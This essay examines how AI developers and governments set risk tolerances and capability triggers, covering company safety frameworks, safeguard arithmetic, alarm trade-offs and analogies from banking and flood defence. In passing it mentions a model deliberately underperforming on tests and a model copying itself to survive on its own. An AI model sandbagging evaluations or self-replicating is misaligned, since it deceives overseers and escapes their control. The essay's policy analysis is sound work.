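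The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The institute then asked what the risk would be if AI could match a team of expert virologists on a test of solving practical laboratory problems, and the median answer rose to 1.5%. For an epidemic of the minimum size, that increase would raise expected deaths from 300 to 1,500 a year. Experts thought that combining safeguards on AI models with compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders would bring the risk back down to about 0.4%.

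This is a useful design for an early warning because the panel interpreted a test result, estimated how much it should worry people and suggested a response. The institute also asked when AI would match the virologists, and most of the experts expected it after 2030. It then checked this with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

So by the panel's own reasoning, the higher estimate already applied. That may not hold, because answering questions about laboratory problems is easier than solving them in the lab, and the experts might have revised their 1.5% once they saw how the capability had arrived. But it is hard to explain away their error about the date, which was at least five years off even though they knew a great deal about biology.

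Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue more broadly in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster needs either a set of similar past events or a well-tested theory. Car insurers have millions of past accidents, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path. Neither exists for human extinction caused by AI, so they think the estimates are personal judgements that look precise because they are given as numbers. In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Long discussion did little to narrow the gap.

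A good record on other questions doesn't settle who is right, because someone can be excellent at forecasting elections and poor at judging very rare disasters. Waiting won't help much either, even for the less extreme event in the biological study. If the yearly risk is 0.3%, there is a 97% chance of getting through ten years without such an epidemic. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%, so ten years without one would barely help anyone tell the two estimates apart.

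Narayanan and Kapoor still support forecasts of AI milestones, such as results on particular tests, and of economic effects, because the outcomes become known and forecasters can build a track record. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates of the extreme risks. In practice, that means low-regret measures, which leave the expensive decisions open.

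The biological study contains both kinds of forecast, and the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer was wrong. This supports their view in one respect, since the error could be discovered only because the question had an answer. The panel's estimate of what the test result would mean may still be useful if officials keep running the test. A government that had scheduled its next biosecurity review by the panel's dates would have held it about five years late.

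## How much risk is tolerated, and when that level may change

If forecasters put the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic at 1.5%, officials still have to decide whether that is too much. They need a risk tolerance to do this, which they can state as a probability or a capability.

### Probabilities and capabilities

Older industries express the risk they tolerate as a probability. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. The United States has a little under 100 reactors, so if each just met the benchmark, one would damage its core about once a century. Aviation authorities require that any single equipment failure capable of destroying an airliner occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as intolerable for a member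 of the public, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. In between, it expects companies to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so is out of all proportion to the benefit.

Engineers can check such limits against decades of accident records. AI companies have no comparable records for biological attacks, so they mostly name a capability that a model must not have without safeguards. For example, under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases a model that could meaningfully help novices make a known biological weapon. If a model reaches a higher level, called Critical, the company must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

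Testers can check for a capability more easily than they can estimate a probability, but a capability limit doesn't show how much risk the company accepts. A model that gives "meaningful help" might add 0.01% to the yearly risk of an attack, or 1%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that a company first set a risk threshold, such as a limit on how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a given amount of damage from cybercrime. The company would use that threshold to help choose its capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those, because risk estimates are still too unreliable for everyday decisions. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to safeguards, pairing each level of danger with a level of protection that would keep the remaining risk within what the company tolerates.

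Companies have so far done only part of this. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law. The framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but it doesn't give a probability. A 1% yearly chance of such an incident and a one-in-a-million chance would both be risks of severe harm, though hardly anyone would treat them alike.

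### From a tolerance to a safeguard

The level of risk that officials tolerate can determine how good a safeguard has to be. Suppose, as a made-up example, that ten groups a year seriously attempt a biological attack and each has a 0.01% chance of success. The yearly risk is then about 0.1%. A new AI model would raise each group's chance to 0.1%, and the yearly risk to about 1%. If officials will tolerate a yearly risk of 0.2%, a safeguard has to lower the risk from about 1% to 0.2% or less.

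Let *N* be the number of attempts, *p*₀ the chance of success without the model's help, *p*₁ the chance with it, and *d* the share of attempts in which safeguards deny that help. For small probabilities:

yearly risk ≈ *N* × (*d* × *p*₀ + (1 − *d*) × *p*₁)

Keeping the yearly risk at 0.2% requires an average chance per attempt of 0.02%, so *d* must be (0.1 − 0.02)/(0.1 − 0.01), or about 89%. This gives the developer a target it can test, which the phrase "sufficient safeguards" doesn't provide.

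The target is only as good as the guesses behind it. The table changes one of them at a time:

| Assumption | Yearly risk without safeguards | Share of attempts to deny help |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1% | 89% |
| 5 attempts a year | 0.5% | 67% |
| 20 attempts a year | 2% | 100% |
| Model raises the chance to 0.03% | 0.3% | 50% |
| Model raises the chance to 0.3% | 3% | 97% |

Errors in these estimates also multiply. If there could be 5 to 20 attempts a year, and the model could raise each attempt's chance of success to between 0.03% and 0.3%, the yearly risk without safeguards is between 0.15% and 6%. The model needs no safeguards if the risk is at the bottom of this range, but even perfect ones would only just be enough if it is at the top.

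A middle guess understates the average risk, because the high possibilities raise the average more than the low ones reduce it. If the model is equally likely to raise the chance to 0.03% or 0.3%, the average yearly risk with ten attempts is 1.65%, and safeguards have to deny help in about 94% of attempts. Uncertainty is therefore a reason for stronger safeguards. OpenAI adds safety margins when it assesses remaining risk, and it has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had.

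Denying help in 89% of attempts is also much harder than blocking 89% of requests, since an attacker can ask again. If each request has an independent 89% chance of being blocked, an attacker who makes ten requests has a 69% chance of getting at least one through. To stop 89% of attackers who make ten requests, the safeguard has to block nearly 99% of requests.

### Absolute and marginal risk

In the row with 20 attempts, the yearly risk would be 0.2% even without the model. An absolute limit, which covers the whole risk, would then require perfect safeguards for reasons that have little to do with the developer. A limit on marginal risk covers only what the model adds. If officials allow the model to add 0.1 percentage points, safeguards must deny help in about 94% of the 20 attempts, which is demanding but conceivable.

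Marginal risk is hard to use because someone has to choose what to compare the model with. If a rival already sells an equally capable model without safeguards, attackers can use that one. The yearly risk in the original example is then 1% whatever a careful developer does, and the developer can truthfully say that dropping its own safeguards would change very little. Small additions also accumulate when each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Nine releases that each add 0.1 percentage points would raise the risk from 0.1% to 1% without any of them exceeding the limit.

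Fixing the date of the baseline prevents this. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic measures help with new kinds of biological and chemical weapons against a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. But both companies can take rivals' current models into account when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, so the standard for the final decision can still change even if the capability baseline is fixed.

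### What "adaptive" can mean

A company that calls its risk management adaptive may be updating its estimates, replacing its safeguards or changing its tolerance.

New estimates don't change the 0.2% tolerance. Officials might learn, for example, that there are five attempts a year instead of ten. In 2024, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it had concluded that the level of ability it first had in mind did not require them. New safeguards also leave the tolerance unchanged. The developer might replace one filter with another that works better or costs less.

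Changing the tolerance means deciding to accept a different level of risk. If officials in the example accepted 0.5% instead of 0.2%, safeguards would have to deny help in only 56% of attempts. Scientists and engineers can judge whether an estimate or a filter is sound, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk other people should accept.

It can be hard to tell from outside which of these has happened. Suppose a developer's safeguards deny help in only 75% of attempts. The developer could release the model openly by raising its tolerance to 0.325%, or by keeping the tolerance at 0.2% and halving its estimate of *p*₁ to 0.05%, which would make the same safeguards sufficient. The public would face the same model either way, but only raising the tolerance would look like a loosening.

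Rewriting a threshold can have the same effect. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Before, a model reached the threshold if it could "significantly help" a capable team create weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since then, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model has to be able to replace scarce, world-leading experts, but the weapons need only be about as destructive as COVID-19. Anthropic said the new wording matched the danger better, which may be true. But because the threshold now covers less destructive weapons while requiring more capable help from the model, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company tolerates more risk or less.

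### Reasons to change a tolerance

The level of risk people tolerate depends on the benefits they expect, so it can reasonably change when those benefits do. If a model turns out to speed up vaccine research, people may accept more risk to have it. But a benefit justifies more risk only if the safeguards would take that benefit away. A filter that blocks weapons work without affecting vaccine research gives no reason to tolerate more risk, but one that also keeps half of all virologists from using the model might.

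There is less reason to tolerate a dangerous model if a safer one can do most of the same work. Tolerance should also be lower when a release can't be reversed. A company that accepts a 0.2% yearly risk of disaster from a model on its own servers can withdraw the model after a year. If it publishes the weights, it can't withdraw them, and if the same yearly risk lasts for 20 years, the total chance of disaster is about 3.9%.

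Public consent can raise or lower the level of risk that is tolerated. People generally accept more danger from things they choose, such as skiing, than from things others impose on them. An epidemic started with an AI model's help would mostly kill people who had never agreed to the risk, including many who had never used the model.

A company may find a reason to loosen its risk limit whenever the limit would block a release. If it does so every time, the limit doesn't constrain it. But people also examine a limit most carefully when it would block a release, so some changes made under pressure will be right. A useful test is whether the new evidence would have persuaded the company a year earlier, when no release depended on it.

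### Anthropic drops its implied promise to pause

Until 2026, Anthropic described its safety framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models unless it could keep their risk "below acceptable levels". This implied that it would pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the promise and gave much more weight to risk across the whole industry.

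Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund describe another reason in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because reaching one could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

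Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep at least its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons. Its old policy would have required security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model at higher capability levels. The company now recommends that level of security for the industry instead. It also publishes an overall assessment of its models' risks every three to six months. If it thinks the risk across the industry is high but goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it has to explain the comparison and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

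Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it has caught up with their safety measures. A revision in April added that it might pause in other cases too, and by July the wording was that it would "strongly consider" doing so. This is better than saying nothing about those cases, but it isn't a trigger, because no level of risk obliges the company to stop.

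Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), disliked the change at first but became more positive on closer study. They still think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking that promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, while a report admitting to high risk will probably attract less attention. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra transparency. They argue that Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of safety staff, and that by its own logic it should push harder for regulation. Anthropic also still largely judges its own progress.

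However, Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. A footnote in the old policy contained an escape clause that at first covered only an "extreme emergency". From the second version, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Retaining the promise to pause and then using the clause would have tempted the company to understate the risk it was adding. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody would keep. They also point out that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place, and they value its reports on models it uses only internally.

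They seem right about honesty, but another of their observations deserves more weight. Anthropic's old policy started with strong future safeguards and let the company weaken them if rivals did not match them. The new policy starts lower and adds stronger safeguards if rivals do or if Anthropic has a clear lead. If every company copied the old policy, they could all keep strong safeguards while each waited for another to weaken first, but if every company copies the new one and none has a clear lead, they could all stay at the lower level while each waits for another to improve. The collective action problem is real, but the new policy does less to solve it than the old one would have if companies had kept to it.

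### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers a similar situation. If the company can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It may do so only if:

- it judges that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
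- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, after previously refusing to release anything above "medium risk". This makes the change sound somewhat larger than it was. The clause about rival releases concerns the level of safeguards and doesn't remove the need for them. OpenAI also stopped using the "medium" level. It used to repeat its capability tests on models with safeguards added, but it came to regard that method as flawed and now assesses the safeguards separately.

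The conditions are sensible, but the minimum safeguards they require can fall as competitors' safeguards get weaker. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards deny help in 89% of attempts and a rival's in 50%. OpenAI could go down to 60% and still be more protective. If a newcomer then released a similar model that denied help in only 20%, OpenAI could go lower again. It would have to judge each time that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased, but that becomes easier to argue as the market gets more dangerous.

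OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group must also consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions don't apply to that judgment, so OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards because of a rival without invoking the clause or announcing that it had done so.

More basically, it is unclear what standard OpenAI would be loosening. Its framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that the company doesn't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". If outsiders don't know whether the standard means denying help in 89% of attempts or 60%, they can't tell when it changes.

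The clause appears to remain in force. When OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that a model had met its Critical threshold for cyberattacks, it still linked to the April 2025 framework. Two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had promised to revise that framework and described stricter safeguards and a partial pause in training. So in this case the company tightened its precautions as the limit began to constrain it. The revision will be a better test, because OpenAI will already have models at the Critical level when it writes it.

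### Making a limit hard to loosen

Both companies have some rules for changing their policies:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the remaining risk | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses |
| Role of the board | Must approve if rivals' risks play a major part in the decision | Can reverse a decision |
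| Who decides on changes to the safety framework | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Company leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group |
| When the public learns of a change | On or before the day it takes effect | For the *Frontier Governance Framework*, within 30 days of a material change |

Anthropic's rules are somewhat stronger, mainly because of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The trust must approve any decision to go ahead that depends heavily on rivals' risks, and since April 2026 it has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without them. But at both companies, the people who decide owe their positions to the company or its governing bodies. Neither company promises to announce a change before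 it takes effect, so the public may hear of it too late to object.

Published reasons would be more useful if companies had to state whether each change reflects a new estimate of risk, a new safeguard or a new tolerance for risk, and whether it allows more risk. Anthropic revised its policy four times in the 19 weeks after version 3.0 took effect. It published a summary of the changes each time, but not always its reasons. Readers still have to compare the versions line by line to find that some changes tighten the policy, some loosen it and some do both.

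Outside approval would help most when a company wants to raise its risk tolerance. It would keep the assessment of evidence somewhat separate from the decision, as in the five US programmes that McCray and colleagues singled out. A company could also agree that a looser limit will apply only to models it has not yet begun to test. It could then still correct a limit that was too strict, but could not loosen one to let through a model that had just failed it.

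Tightening a limit should be easier than loosening it, because a limit that is too strict for six months usually does less lasting damage than one that is too loose. A single safety officer might be able to tighten a limit overnight, while loosening it would need outside approval and a public explanation. But false alarms would then make the limits stricter and stricter, and Winter and Bullock's example of nuclear power suggests that overly strict limits can also lead to deaths. A fixed review could prevent this buildup by letting an emergency tightening lapse after six months unless reviewers confirmed it.

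### Who may set a tolerance for the public

Companies know their models best, but they will tend to accept more risk than the public would, as the company in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model does. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds. Anthropic comes close to agreeing. It thinks its recommendations would work best if third parties governed all the leading developers and judged whether their safety arguments were good enough.

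A single company also can't set a tolerance for the whole industry. In the original example, the risk without AI is 0.1% and the public will accept 0.2%, which leaves 0.1 points for AI. If five developers each add 0.1 points, the total risk is 0.6%, three times the limit, even though each developer's addition would be within the limit on its own. Someone has to divide up the 0.1 points, but rivals are unlikely to agree on the shares themselves, and competition law might bar them from trying.

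Governments have made decisions like this before. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission invited public comment on its safety goals before adopting them in 1986, and elected politicians could have overruled it. Governments can also keep a risk on a company's list when the company would rather remove it. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 and said it would address the problem in other ways. A year later, it included "harmful manipulation" as a category in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the law, although its approach to that category is still exploratory.

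Governments, too, have limits in deciding how much risk to tolerate. Legislators can worry too little before an accident and too much after one, and few politicians want to announce how many deaths they would accept. An epidemic would also cross borders, so a tolerance set in Washington or Brussels would expose people who had no vote on it. These are good reasons for governments to consult widely and coordinate with one another, but they don't make a company's chief executive a better choice to set the tolerance.

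## Where to set a trigger: false alarms, missed warnings and time to respond

A trigger has to sit below the level of capability that a company or government considers too dangerous. Testers notice that a model has passed a level only when they next test it, and safeguards take time to put in place, while models keep improving. It is fairly easy to calculate how far below the danger level the trigger should be, but harder to decide how many false alarms to accept in return for the earlier warning.

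### Working back from the danger level

Suppose, to pick a round number, that a model would be dangerous without new safeguards once its time horizon reached 100 hours. Officials need six months to put the safeguards in place (*R*), and they test the leading models every three months (*M*). In the worst case, a model passes the trigger the day after a test. Nobody finds out for three months, and the safeguards arrive six months after that. If the time horizon doubles every *d* days, the highest safe trigger is:

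trigger = danger level / 2^((*R* + *M*)/*d*)

With a doubling time of 105 days, nine months contain 2.6 doublings, which is about sixfold growth. The trigger therefore belongs at about 16.5 hours. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Original example | 16.5 hours |
| Doubling time of seven months | 41 hours |
| Doubling time half as long | 2.7 hours |
| Monthly tests | 25 hours |
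| Safeguards ready in two weeks | 50 hours |
| Safeguards need a law that takes two years | 27 minutes |

A higher trigger is better if it still leaves enough time to respond, because the evidence is firmer by then and fewer harmless models set it off. Responding faster allows a much higher trigger than testing more often does. In the last row, where the government needs a new law, the trigger is 27 minutes. Leading models passed that level before the end of 2024, so if 100 hours really were dangerous, such a government should have started work on the law by then.

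The formula takes each measurement at face value, but the measurements are uncertain. The top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times its central estimate. Allowing for an error that large would mean lowering the trigger from 16.5 hours to three, a level that GPT-5 reached in August 2025. The tests METR had in May 2026 could also only just measure 16.5 hours, and the danger level was far beyond their range. Saturation is therefore another reason to set triggers early, even where there is plenty of time to respond.

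Capability also rises in steps. A developer might replace a model at 15 hours with one at 110 and never have a model in between to test. Jumps this large are unusual, but they are a good reason to test partly trained models as well as finished ones.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind builds a gap of this kind into its safety framework. The main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could, without mitigation, pose a heightened risk of severe harm. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced these levels, it promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached one. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), the current version, provides this notice through alert thresholds, set "marginally earlier" than the critical levels to catch models that might reach one before the next full assessment.

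This definition allows for the time between tests but not clearly for the time needed to respond. In the example, a threshold that allowed only for three months between tests would be 55 hours instead of 16.5. If the safeguards then took six months, models could have reached about 330 hours by the time the safeguards were ready. A developer, unlike a government, can hold back a release until its safeguards work. But an unreleased model can still be stolen, and staff may already be using it.

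The company may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress speeds up, which is consistent with the formula when *d* gets shorter. It may also adjust a threshold after an alert if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is a sensible way to deal with a false alarm, but it would also make a real one easy to suppress, and outsiders would have trouble telling which had happened.

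Google DeepMind's alert threshold for cyberattacks has given long notice. Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed it by the middle of 2025. Gemini 3 Pro crossed it too, according to the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the company's older test but none of the 13 in a newer one from start to finish, and the company concluded that it had not reached the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro also crossed the alert threshold, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google DeepMind could not rule out that its newest model, without mitigations, was approaching the critical level (quoted in the blogger Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*).

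So the warning came more than a year ahead. But it stayed on throughout, which meant it could not show whether a model had just passed the threshold or was about to become dangerous.

The alert for biological and other weapons followed a different course. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set it off, and at first Google DeepMind could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level. Further analysis showed that it had not. The company then revised its framework to focus on the additional real-world harm expected from a model rather than on capability alone. Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the alert under the new rules, but the company kept its mitigations in place. Eleven months later, it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was approaching the critical level for biological information. Both judgements may have been right, because at the recent pace capability can grow about ninefold in 11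 months, which is enough to make an all-clear out of date.

In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels to its Frontier Safety Framework. These mark "significant" rather than "severe" harm and call for a proportionate response. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the GovAI team, explains that a tracked level marks a smaller danger that matters in its own right, unlike an alert threshold, which warns that a critical level may be near. The commentary welcomes the change but criticizes the framework for not explaining where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. The framework also has no tracked level for cyberattacks, where an intermediate step would have been most useful.

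### False alarms and missed warnings

Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones but also 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 safe ones, so only 45 of the 140 alarms, or about 32%, are real.

Most alarms are false because few models are dangerous, but the test is still informative. An alarm raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to 32%, and a clean result lowers it to about 0.6%.

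Testers can change the balance by moving the trigger. These figures are invented, but the pattern is typical:

| Trigger | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Share of alarms that are real | Dangerous models missed, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 30% | 15% | 1 |
| Middle | 90% | 10% | 32% | 5 |
| High | 60% | 2% | 61% | 20 |

Moving the trigger only exchanges one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, testers need a better test.

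The share of alarms that are real also depends on how many models are dangerous. With the middle trigger, about 8% of alarms are real if 1% of models are dangerous, and about 69% are real if 20% are. If the share of dangerous models is rising, almost all of a test's alarms can be false for years before most of them become real. Past false alarms are therefore a poor reason to ignore a new alarm.

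### Matching the response to the alarm

A 32% chance of danger justifies a response that does little harm, but not one that does a lot. Suppose a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm, which makes the expected harm 32 units. Delaying a release for two weeks while outsiders examine the model might do 1 unit of harm, so it is easily worth it. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses rely on might do 50, so officials should want more than one alarm before doing that.

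A second test of the same quality can supply the confirmation. If its errors are independent of the first test's, a model that fails both has an 81% chance of being dangerous. The drawback is that dangerous models now have two chances to slip through, so the tests together miss 9.5 of the 50 on average instead of 5. For all 1,000 models, leaving out the cost of testing, the totals are:

| Policy | Cost of responses | Harm from dangerous models | Total |
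|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every alarm | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Withdraw the model after every alarm | 7,000 | 500 | 7,500 |
| Hold the release after an alarm, and withdraw the model if a second test agrees | 2,640 | 950 | 3,590 |

Reacting strongly to every alarm turns out to be worse than having no test at all, but this depends on the size of the harm. If each dangerous model did 1,000 units of harm, immediate withdrawal and waiting for confirmation would be about equally bad. If each did more, immediate withdrawal would be better. The comparison also depends on how independent the two tests are. A model that deliberately does badly on one test may do the same on the next, and a quirk that caused one false alarm can easily cause another.

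There is an awkward conflict here with the formula for placing the trigger. The slowest responses have to start earliest, when the evidence is weakest, and they are often the expensive ones that need the most confirmation. Part of the answer is to separate preparing a measure from using it. A legislature can pass a law now whose strictest powers lie dormant until a trigger is reached. Most of the two years is then over before the alarm, and the costly step takes weeks. For the danger level of 100 hours, with tests every three months, the result might look like this:

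| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| 5 hours | Officials prepare rules and powers that take a year to put in place, but don't use them |
| 16.5 hours | Developers start the six months of work on stronger safeguards |
| 50 hours | Developers hold back new releases while outside testers repeat the tests |
| A second test confirms the result | Developers restrict access until the safeguards work |

The last two steps together have to fit into two weeks, so the outside testers need their contracts and access beforehand. Somebody also has to check that the safeguards work, because a developer could respond to the alarm on time with something that doesn't help. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) want developers to pair each risk threshold with a safeguard threshold, include a margin for surprises, and pause if they can't meet the safeguard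 threshold.

### Bank capital and the Thames

Bank regulators have used a graded trigger for years. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, introduced a countercyclical buffer. Banks build up this extra capital (owners' money that can absorb losses) while lending is booming and may use it when lending collapses. Regulators set the buffer using the credit-to-GDP gap as a guide. The gap is the difference between a country's ratio of private debt to national income and that ratio's long-run trend.

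Under the committee's 2010 guidance, the buffer is zero if the gap is below 2 percentage points. It reaches 2.5% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk, if the gap is 10 points or more. In between it rises in a straight line:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2)/8

A gap of 6 points therefore suggests a buffer of 1.25%. Banks gain little by staying just below a threshold, because the requirement rises from zero. They normally get up to 12 months' notice of an increase, while a cut takes effect at once. Under what the committee calls "guided discretion", national regulators must take the gap into account and explain their decisions, but may set a different buffer from the one the formula suggests.

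The credit-to-GDP gap has a mixed record. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements compared many indicators across dozens of countries and found the gap to be the best single warning of banking crises, but it is hard to measure in real time. Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl of the US Federal Reserve showed in 2011 that later revisions to the US gap were about as large as the gap itself, mainly because a trend is hard to estimate at its most recent point. The trend also stays high for years after a long boom, which can hide the start of the next one.

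Discretion also had a drawback. When the pandemic struck in 2020, many countries had their countercyclical capital buffer set at zero, so they had nothing to release. Britain could cut its buffer from 1% to zero, but the United States had never raised its own. No measure of lending would have predicted the pandemic. Some regulators have since decided to keep a positive buffer in normal times, which the Basel Committee supported in 2022. The most useful lesson for AI policy seems to be that some protection should be in place all the time, with the indicator used to decide when to add more.

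The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the British government approved in 2012, is meant to protect London from a much slower danger, tidal flooding, for the rest of the century. Nobody knows how fast the sea will rise, so the planners tied their decisions to water levels rather than to one forecast. They worked out the level at which each set of defences would no longer be enough, then counted back the years needed to design, fund and build the next. They will have to decide sooner if the sea rises faster. The agency monitors ten indicators, including the sea level, the condition of the defences and how often the Thames Barrier closes. It also holds fixed reviews, of the indicators about every five years and of the whole plan every ten.

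The government is due to decide by 2040 how to replace or upgrade the barrier, which leaves 30 years to finish the work by 2070. The agency has already moved some of the plan's dates. In its 2023 update, it brought forward the raising of defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. That is a bigger change than most of the American review programmes that McCray and colleagues examined had produced, but the most expensive decision, on the barrier itself, is still to come.

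The plan also shows why a single reading can mislead. The agency regards about 50 closures of the barrier a year as the most it can reliably manage, and it closed the barrier 50 times in the winter of 2013–14. Most of those closures were to relieve river flooding after exceptional rain, and the number soon fell back. An automatic rule based on one year's closures could have started a project worth billions of pounds because of a wet winter. But the sea rises by a few millimetres a year, so the agency had time to wait for a trend. At AI's recent pace, waiting a year for a trend would mean 11-fold growth.

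### Mehta's version for AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes applying the bank rules directly to AI. It argues that companies' safety frameworks deal with one model at a time, much as bank rules before 2008 dealt with one bank at a time, and that nobody watches risk build up across the industry. The proposal covers the models that developers use internally. It combines a channel for reporting dangers to government with "buffers", meaning safeguards such as isolating a model from networks, limiting how fast its use can spread and requiring outside audits. The required strength of these buffers depends on three measurements.

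Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do. It multiplies the model's effective training compute by its autonomy and its reach, each scored from 0 to 1. Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, giving less weight to testers who work for the developer or have limited access. The Alignment Robustness Score, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions.

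Mehta works through an imaginary model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. An autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15 give a compute-at-risk of about 3.2 × 10^25, below the top tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25. But the developer has disclosed little about what the model may do, so the autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and the reach 0.25. The rule uses those upper values, and the result of 6.4 × 10^25 puts the model in the top tier:

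| Measurement | Result | Requirement in the top tier |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-at-risk, upper value | 6.4 × 10^25 | Tier starts at 5 × 10^25 |
| Weighted red-team hours | 588 | At least 1,000 |
| Robustness score | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

The developer would have to isolate the model, stop it from writing to the company's software systems, freeze the number of users and arrange an independent evaluation. Using the upper values is clever because it puts a secretive developer at a disadvantage.

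The red-team figure started as 1,680 hours. The developer's own staff did 1,200 of these, and each of those hours counts as only 0.3. The discount is sensible, but a rich company can still reach the target by paying for more hours. The developer could close the gap with about 1,370 more hours of internal work, which is about a month's work for eight people. Mehta suggests giving less credit for hours that repeat earlier testing, which would help if someone could judge what counts as repetition.

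Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index for the industry as a whole, which would serve the same purpose as the credit-to-GDP gap in banking. It would track the growth of total compute-at-risk at the most important developers, progress on standard tests of AI agents, and any crossing of a dangerous-capability threshold that developers declared in advance. Safeguards would tighten when the index rose and relax in calmer periods. As in bank regulation, officials would have to respond to the index publicly but could depart from it.

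The ordinary level of safeguards depends on trailing measures, which look back over a period of weeks to a few quarters. A developer therefore gains less by manipulating one result or timing a release. But trailing measures react late to a sudden jump, so a dangerous test result can trigger tighter safeguards immediately. Using trailing measures for routine decisions and single test results for emergencies seems right.

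Mehta says that hardly any of the numbers are ready for use. The tiers and minimum scores are illustrations, the weights for testers' access are placeholders, and the paper contains no experiments. Nobody has decided how to combine the parts of the surge index or what level of the index should trigger tighter safeguards. Pilot projects would have to supply all of this.

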